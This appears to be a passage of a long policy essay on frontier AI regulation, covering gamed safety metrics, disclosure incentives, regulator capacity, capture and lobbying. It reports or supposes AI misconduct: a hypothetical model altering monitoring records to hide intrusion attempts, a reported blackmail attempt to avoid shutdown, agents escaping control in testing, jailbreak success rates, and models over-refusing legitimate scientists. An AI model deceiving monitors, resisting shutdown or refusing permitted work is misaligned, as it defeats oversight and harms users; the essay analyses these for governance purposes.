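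David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested this in a 2003 study of elderly Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states. They followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery, because a hospital can choose whom it operates on but has little control over who has a heart attack. They measured how ill each patient was by the cost of the patient's hospital care in the previous year.

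After the report cards came out, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were less severely ill than before, by roughly 4 to 5 percent relative to other states. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no similar change. A heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sick patients became more likely to reach the hospitals best suited to treat them, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse overall, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

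The official scores were much more encouraging. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992. Better surgery probably explains some of the fall, but the rate didn't measure what happened to patients who weren't operated on.

If outsiders score an AI developer on how often its model refuses dangerous questions about biology, the developer could raise its score by making the model refuse legitimate scientists as well. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's work to protect model weights, which the old policy emphasised, took effort away from more ordinary security work.

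Anthropic's new roadmap has the same weakness. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons, and had compared the system with the outside researchers it pays to find such flaws. This is probably real progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and the goal didn't cover other kinds of misuse.

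The hospital study also suggests a remedy, measuring everyone at risk and not just the cases a provider selects. For AI, that would mean counting incidents and successful attacks across all of a developer's models, including internal ones. Evaluators could also keep some tests secret and change them often, so that developers can't train for them.

### Candid companies and silent ones

A company that publishes a frightening test result gives reporters a story they wouldn't have had if it had never run the test. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, an article about a change to Anthropic's usage policy, mentions three incidents, which Anthropic itself had disclosed, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The article also says that Claude tried to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and explains only later that the user was fictional.

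In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute objected to the race rather than the announcement, though a rival without such a policy would have had nothing to announce.

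Candour can also create legal trouble. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that the company disclosed itself.

These cases don't show that developers benefit overall from staying silent. Anthropic still ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because it publishes so much. Nobody seems to have compared the press coverage of candid and silent companies with similar safety records. Much of the criticism of Anthropic has also been about a broken promise, and that criticism is deserved. Still, a developer's lawyers can see that its disclosures will appear in hostile articles and lawsuits.

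The most direct remedy is to make all developers answer the same questions, so that a company can't avoid bad press by staying silent. Reporters can help by asking rivals whether they ran the same test. California's yearly incident summaries will be anonymous, which will protect a candid developer from embarrassment but also prevent the public from giving it credit.

### Disclosures that help rivals

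Openness can also be dangerous if it tells developers how close the race is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance gives each team a level of capability.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes it slower.
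3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
4. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

In the paper's model, a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

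Suppose two such teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know these figures. The weaker team drops its safety level to zero in the hope of winning, which gives it a score of 0.6. The stronger team can then set its safety level just under 0.2, the size of its lead, and still win, but the chance of disaster is about 80 percent. With a lead of 0.7, it could have cut that chance to about 30 percent.

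The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50 percent | 0 percent |
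| Only its own capability | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67 percent | 42 percent |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing has to consider that it may already be ahead, in which case cutting corners would be a needless risk. But real developers already know a good deal about their own models, so the effect of disclosure depends on how they respond to learning about a rival's. In this example, learning about a rival's model doesn't change the danger when the maximum is 1, but raises it from 33 to 42 percent when the maximum is 2.

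The result depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, every safeguard slows a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once, without being able to make an agreement or respond to the other. Real developers share a market and release new models every few months, and some safeguards barely slow them down. The part about close races is more realistic. Anthropic gave up its pause because a rival was close behind, much as the stronger team in the example gives up safety.

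The model covers disclosures about capability, not safety. A company that learns a rival has good filters against bioweapons doesn't learn how close that rival is to winning. Safety disclosures may even help. Anthropic, for example, has promised to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost, and it can only match safeguards it knows about. News that a rival has weak safeguards could have the opposite effect. Many documents contain both kinds of information. When a system card reports a model's hacking skills, the public learns about the risk and competitors learn how good the model is.

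Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, whether or not the American public does. He would tell the public what the newest systems can do and let scientists criticise the case for their safety, while keeping the model weights secret.

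That is one expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a disclosure speeds up a rival. Until someone does, Kolt and colleagues' proposal to show the details of training runs only to governments is a sensible compromise.

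## Whether regulators have the knowledge and staff they need

If developers show their most sensitive information only to governments, rivals can't exploit it, but a handful of officials may be the only outsiders who can notice a problem. Those officials have to understand what they read, know when to ask for more, and be able to act on what they find. Most of the agencies that now have this job are new to AI, and some are still hiring.

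### The path of one incident report

Suppose in February 2027 staff at Larkfield, the invented developer, find that a model working on the company's own software has been altering the activity records that a monitoring program reads. The changes hid several attempts to break into the network of a company that makes hospital drug pumps. The attempts failed and nobody was harmed. Larkfield concludes that this is still a critical safety incident, because the model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Larkfield has 72 hours to report the incident to DIGIT, the new office in New York's financial regulator.

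Larkfield could write its report in one paragraph. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. DIGIT needs someone on duty to open the report, since the deadline may fall on a Saturday night. It also needs somewhere secure to keep the report, since the text may describe a working attack.

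An official then has to judge how urgent the report is. The model may still be running, and the pump maker may not know about the attempts. An official who knows software security would ask about both within minutes, but one without that knowledge might mistake the report for a routine record-keeping fault. DIGIT must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

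The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that people often confuse three tools. In Larkfield's case, warning the pump maker is incident response, explaining to DIGIT what went wrong is incident reporting, and telling other developers how the model fooled its monitor is information sharing. An office that only processes reports could handle this one correctly and never call the pump maker.

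The technical reading is harder because a software fault might have overwritten the same records. To work out whether the model really hid its actions, someone needs the original records, the model's written reasoning and, ideally, the model itself with enough computing power to repeat the task. Without them, DIGIT has to accept Larkfield's explanation.

If Larkfield sends only a two-page summary, DIGIT needs legal power to get the rest. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT write rules requiring more information after an incident, but doesn't let it subpoena documents. It can pass the report to the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas. The European AI Office is better placed, because it can demand information itself and the Commission can fine a company that answers falsely. Even a subpoena may not produce much quickly, as California found when it asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

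DIGIT can then close the file or refer the case to another agency, but it can't order Larkfield to switch the model off. The attorney general can seek penalties under the Act for a missing report, a misleading statement or a breach of the company's own framework. If Larkfield reported on time, told the truth and followed a weak framework, it may have done nothing punishable under the Act, even if the incident was alarming. The attorney general would then have to rely on older laws.

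Afterwards, someone should check that Larkfield fixed the problem. In New York, a developer that learns more about an incident "may" file an amended report, so unless DIGIT makes a stricter rule, Larkfield would not have to add anything to its first paragraph. Europe's code of practice is stricter, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also explain the chain of events, the root cause and what they have done about it.

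### How many reports an agency can handle

Few incidents currently have to be reported, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the pressure on California to lower its reporting threshold after the summer's hacking incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that developers report more kinds of incident, and that California cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours.

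Both changes would give officials earlier warning, but also much more to read. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 or so times it lost control of its agents in testing, and an expert needed two days to assess each case, two experts doing nothing else would need about four months to assess them all. Reports written after two days would also contain more guesses than those written after two weeks, so officials would have to follow up with the company more often.

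Lawmakers will also have to define clearly what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites cybersecurity as a warning. The United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later it still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

The panel would also let California order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system. Deciding whether to do so would require at least as much skill as any step in Larkfield's case. Acting on a false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, while waiting for certainty could let an attack continue.

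### Staff, money and powers

The California figures in this table are the governor's proposals for the year starting July 2026, taken from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), and the final budget may differ. The European and British bodies gave their figures in 2025, and CAISI's figure is from the 2026 federal budget, so the figures allow only a rough comparison.

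| Body | Staff and money | How it gets information | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff for all its work | Can demand it | Can demand it |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year | By agreement | By agreement |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million a year | By agreement | By agreement |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 posts and $618,000 a year for SB 53 | Developers must file reports and risk summaries | No right under SB 53 |
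| California Attorney General | 8 posts and $2.2 million for SB 53 | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Only through a legal case |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026, total size unclear | Developers must file reports and risk summaries, and it can make rules requiring more | No right under the RAISE Act |
| New York Attorney General's AI unit | Hiring in November 2026, size unclear | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Only through a legal case |

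Only the European AI Office can both run its own tests and demand the access it needs. But its staff figure includes people working on everything from research funding to rules for other kinds of AI, so the number working on the safety of frontier models is much smaller.

The proposed budget for California's Office of Emergency Services included $3 billion and 1,914 posts, but only two of those posts were for SB 53. The same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. When the legislature passed SB 53, it had no estimate of what the bill would cost the agency, because late amendments had changed the agency's role. The attorney general would get four times as many posts as the agency, which receives the reports, so California could have fewer staff to detect breaches than to prosecute them.

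Outside help has eased the shortage. The California Council on Science and Technology placed an AI science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services in June 2026 and another at the state's Department of Technology (CCST, 2026). The first, Michael Chen, came from METR, where he helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI agents. He could probably tell whether Larkfield's explanation made sense, but the agency would lose much of its expertise if he left.

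Size doesn't guarantee technical competence either. The Office of Emergency Services originally expected to finish replacing California's emergency-call system in 2022. It paused the project in late 2024 after the first 23 call centres to switch had problems, reportedly including lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. The committee's staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. A telephone network is very different from a frontier model, but overseeing either requires state staff who can tell when a supplier's assurances are wrong.

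New York started hiring late. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the official in charge of the RAISE Act. He started in September 2026, less than four months before the Act takes effect, though staff from the financial regulator with experience of AI and cybersecurity were already working on it. DIGIT's funding may be more secure than California's, because large developers must share the cost of running the system and can't refuse to pay because they dislike the office.

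DIGIT will also be able to call on the new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. This could give New York technical knowledge that DIGIT lacks. The centre will still need access to the models, and the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to provide it.

The attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was looking for attorneys to staff it. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, comes from the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, according to EconoTimes. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots, data security, fake performers in advertisements and intimate images,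 and it will give technical advice to other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Frontier safety will compete for the unit's time with cases that have identifiable victims, which are easier to prove and to explain to a jury.

### Acting early or waiting

Deciding when to regulate is especially hard for a government with too little expertise. If California had written detailed testing rules in 2024, it might have required biology quizzes like the ones that proved inconclusive for Anthropic. Companies would then have kept spending money on an uninformative test until the state passed another law to change the rule. If California waits for clear proof of danger, it may get that proof from a successful attack on a hospital.

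Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The checking is the weak point, because the state learns nothing while it waits if nobody at the agency can interpret a risk summary.

Besides better incident reporting, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advise California to build its capacity for testing and assessment and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also point to three early choices that will affect how the state manages risks for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks must be, and how officials triage incident reports. In each, the state must balance getting more information against having time to use it.

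Covering only the largest companies keeps the workload small, but smaller companies can also build dangerous models, and they don't have to publish a framework or send risk summaries. Two officials could handle a few more companies, but not hundreds. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the Department of Technology can advise the legislature on changing which companies the law covers. That makes sense, because a fixed threshold for computing power will become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less.

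SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for disclosure, so one company can describe its tests precisely while another describes them vaguely, and officials will struggle to compare them. Requiring frameworks to specify every detail of a test would make breaches easier to prove but could lock in a bad method. A reasonable compromise would be for each framework to state what the company will measure and which results would stop a release, but leave the choice of test open.

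In triage, it may be better to start with reports of incidents in which harm could still be happening than with the most serious reports, because a company may not know after 72 hours how serious an incident is. Near misses also matter, and Wei and Heim count them as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If Larkfield and two rivals each reported one model that altered its activity records, each company might treat its own case as a fluke. Only an official who had read all three reports would see that the companies shared a weakness.

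### Relying on the companies

Government testers need staff who understand frontier models, access to those models, and computers powerful enough to run them. Developers have more of all three. A tester without such computers has to send its questions to the developer's machines, where the developer may be able to see which weaknesses the tester is looking for.

Governments also pay much less than AI developers. In 2025 ordinary federal salaries in the United States could not exceed $195,200 a year, while Anthropic advertised some research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares. California's proposal averages $309,000 for each SB 53 post at the Office of Emergency Services, but that presumably has to cover benefits and the new reporting system as well as salaries. Some experts accept lower pay because they care about the work or want to influence policy, but an agency will find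 it harder to fill fifty posts this way than a few.

Because so few people have the right experience, they move between the same organisations. Since working on the Carnegie study, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but officials may come to see problems as the industry does.

Testers who need a company's permission must consider whether it will invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Private evaluators also sign contracts with the companies they assess. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on auditing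 laws, called this a possible conflict of interest. Public testers don't need the companies' money, but UK AISI had no remedy when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access.

### What small expert teams have found

A small team can still learn things a company hasn't told the public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

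CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models because anyone could download and run them. The US Commerce Department presented the results as evidence of American superiority, so other researchers had good reason to check them. They could do so by running the same models themselves, whereas the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be downloaded.

UK AISI has published findings about models that aren't open to everyone. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting biological-weapons help from one model, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. The public learned that safeguards were improving but could still fail. AISI didn't name the two models, so customers couldn't use the result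 to choose between them.

These examples show that regulators don't need as many experts as the companies to find serious faults. A few good testers with access to a model can do more than a large office that reads summaries. But they can't examine every model in depth. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI had two teams, and each needed the full three weeks before the deadline to test one model, it could test only two of four models submitted on the same day. The developers of the other two could release them without a finished test.

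## How regulators can be captured, politicised or misused

A regulator with enough experts and full access to every model could still make bad decisions. It may serve the companies it oversees, or reward and punish them for their politics. Even a well-meaning regulator may fix a small, visible problem but neglect or worsen a larger one, or keep enforcing a rule that is no longer needed.

Suppose a state agency is deciding what to demand of Larkfield, the invented developer. Each failure could lead to a different bad decision.

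| Failure | Example | Question that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Larkfield's lobbyists persuade the agency to drop a useful plan for outside testing | Did the industry move the policy away from what the public needed? |
| Politicisation | The agency tests Larkfield's models but exempts a rival whose chief executive supports the governor | Would a company with the same conduct and different politics get the same treatment? |
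| Overreaction | After an attack on one drug pump, the agency bans AI from hospital networks, including software that saves more patients than such attacks kill | Would the agency decide the same way if it also counted the harms that got no publicity? |

Overreaction can also lead to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, warns that lawmakers who rush to respond to public anxiety about AI know they lack expertise, so they consult those who have it, mostly the dominant technology companies, which have their own stake in the rules.

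### When an industry controls its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the limit on truck loads in Texas and Louisiana. Trucks that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but those that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

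Industries often win contests over regulation because each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $100 million a year and would be worth $3 a year to each of 300 million Americans. The public would gain $900 million a year and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to campaign for a rule worth $3 a year to them.

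Officials can also absorb an industry's outlook without getting anything in return, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. They may trust people who share their background, move in their social circles or have more prestige, and come to see the industry's problems as those people do.

Professions and businesses threatened by AI could capture an AI regulator, as could AI developers. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all press a central regulator to protect them. Such a regulator might ban a cheap legal chatbot because lawyers disliked it. Ball also thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

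People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected to this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and their book sets a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to:

1. Say what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to challenge it.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
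3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

An industry's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because the public may benefit from the same rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has diluted a regulation that still does some good. Repealing AI laws that suffer only from weak capture would leave the public worse off.

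### What experts think about AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and government. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the most common answers.

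| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A developer persuades officials to regulate the businesses that use its models instead |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators in private |
| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds research that later informs policy |
| Information management | 9 | A company describes a model's benefits to officials and leaves out its risks |
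| Status | 7 | A legislator defers to a famous technical expert |
| Media capture | 7 | A company pays for articles that argue its case |

Experts named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, and it usually leaves no public record, whereas lobbying does. American states built their AI laws around the companies' own safety frameworks, which is a form of agenda-setting but may also have been the best approach available.

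Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors, as the railways did. One of them, an economist, said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy. But they gave their answers before any state had a frontier AI law, and the list may have prompted them to mention channels they otherwise wouldn't have. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about the purpose of regulation will also disagree about whether companies have diverted it from that purpose, so even the first step in proving capture is difficult.

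Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They counted 249 instances, but these include companies breaking or stretching privacy and copyright laws, which is not by itself regulatory capture. The study is a useful guide to where capture might occur, but it doesn't show how often these methods changed a policy for the worse.

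### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies are spending more on lobbying in Washington than ever before.

| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, each a company record, come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These three add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, gave a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

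Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article.

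These figures show that the companies are trying to influence policy, but not that they have succeeded. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) connects the rise with criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, so the companies may be spending more because they are failing to persuade policymakers. The totals also combine spending on very different requests. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). If the companies used that protection to warn one another about dangerous faults, the public would benefit too. A company that lists a bill in its filing doesn't have to say whether it supports every provision, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

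Companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president and some of its investors. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money didn't go to election campaigns.

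The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), an Arabic summary of an Intercept investigation. In one New York district, all groups together spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Before the general election, the networks' spending fell to about $8.5 million, a drop The Intercept attributed to growing public hostility. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less inclined to support a candidate backed by an AI campaign group. Public First is also well funded, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told Infobae that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. But both networks have ties to AI developers, and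 nobody spends on that scale for voters who don't share either company's view.

### Weaker bills and changing jobs

California's SB 53 got weaker on its way through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the state traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. New York's RAISE Act also got weaker after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

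This is better evidence of capture than lobbying totals, because the laws changed in the way the industry wanted. But Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so supporters of SB 53 may have given up the audits to get his signature. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the audits were worth their cost and that legislators dropped them because of lobbying rather than to reach a workable compromise. Illinois has since enacted yearly audits, so the industry evidently can't block them everywhere.

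Moves between government and companies are another possible route to capture. Two people who had advised governments joined AI companies after working on the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, is now at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI safety institute, also went to Anthropic. In the other direction, Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI.

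Research on other agencies shows that such moves can make officials more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and three colleagues, who studied lawyers at the US financial regulator, found in 2015 that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. Researchers can't yet tell which effect applies to AI. They would need to compare an official's decisions about a future employer with decisions about other companies, and there are too few frontier developers and rulings to do so.

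### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to list the laws they considered most burdensome and to use some federal broadband money as leverage.

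A presidential order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, a commentary on the administration's July 2025 strategy, expressed doubt that the White House could exempt developers from state rules on its own.

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry down in its race with China and would be hardest on small companies. Another argument for a national law is that developers sell the same models everywhere, so California's rules affect people in Texas who can't vote for California's legislators. Critics reply that overriding the states makes sense only if Congress first passes an adequate law, because otherwise nobody would regulate frontier developers.

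Wei and colleagues list weak federal rules that override stronger state ones as a possible result of capture. Exame reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in exchange for working with the government, which gave the administration a reason to think that developers would welcome such an override. But the president also opposed regulation on principle, so he may not have needed persuading. The Senate vote is strong evidence that the industry didn't control Congress, and OpenAI has since endorsed the shared state model.

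### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government also influences developers by choosing what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The administration decides what counts as neutral, though the government has a fair reason to avoid software that pushes political opinions on officials. In its AI strategy, the administration also told NIST, the standards agency, to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. A new president could put them back, which would make the guidance look less like technical advice.

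The worst dispute of this kind arose from a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. The next month, the government declared it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon could then remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

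Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the first decision was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an American news report.

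On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision by two votes to one. Its reasoning was close to the Pentagon's argument that the military can't depend on software whose maker may block a lawful mission. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

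The evidence for that fear was weak in places. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the company's training of the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals of some tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

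Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that American companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

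The Pentagon is entitled to buy from a supplier whose terms it prefers, but blacklisting Anthropic also limited what other companies could use. The best test for politicisation would compare Anthropic with a developer that insisted on the same limits but never criticised the government in public. Without that comparison, Lin's ruling is the strongest evidence that officials punished a frontier developer for its opinions, though it covers only one of the two decisions.

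The dispute also shows that outside pressure can work against a safeguard. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business after keeping its limits, and other developers will have noticed the loss.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of checks:

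- Controls to monitor its models and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- An internal team to make sure that the controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of its board to oversee the others

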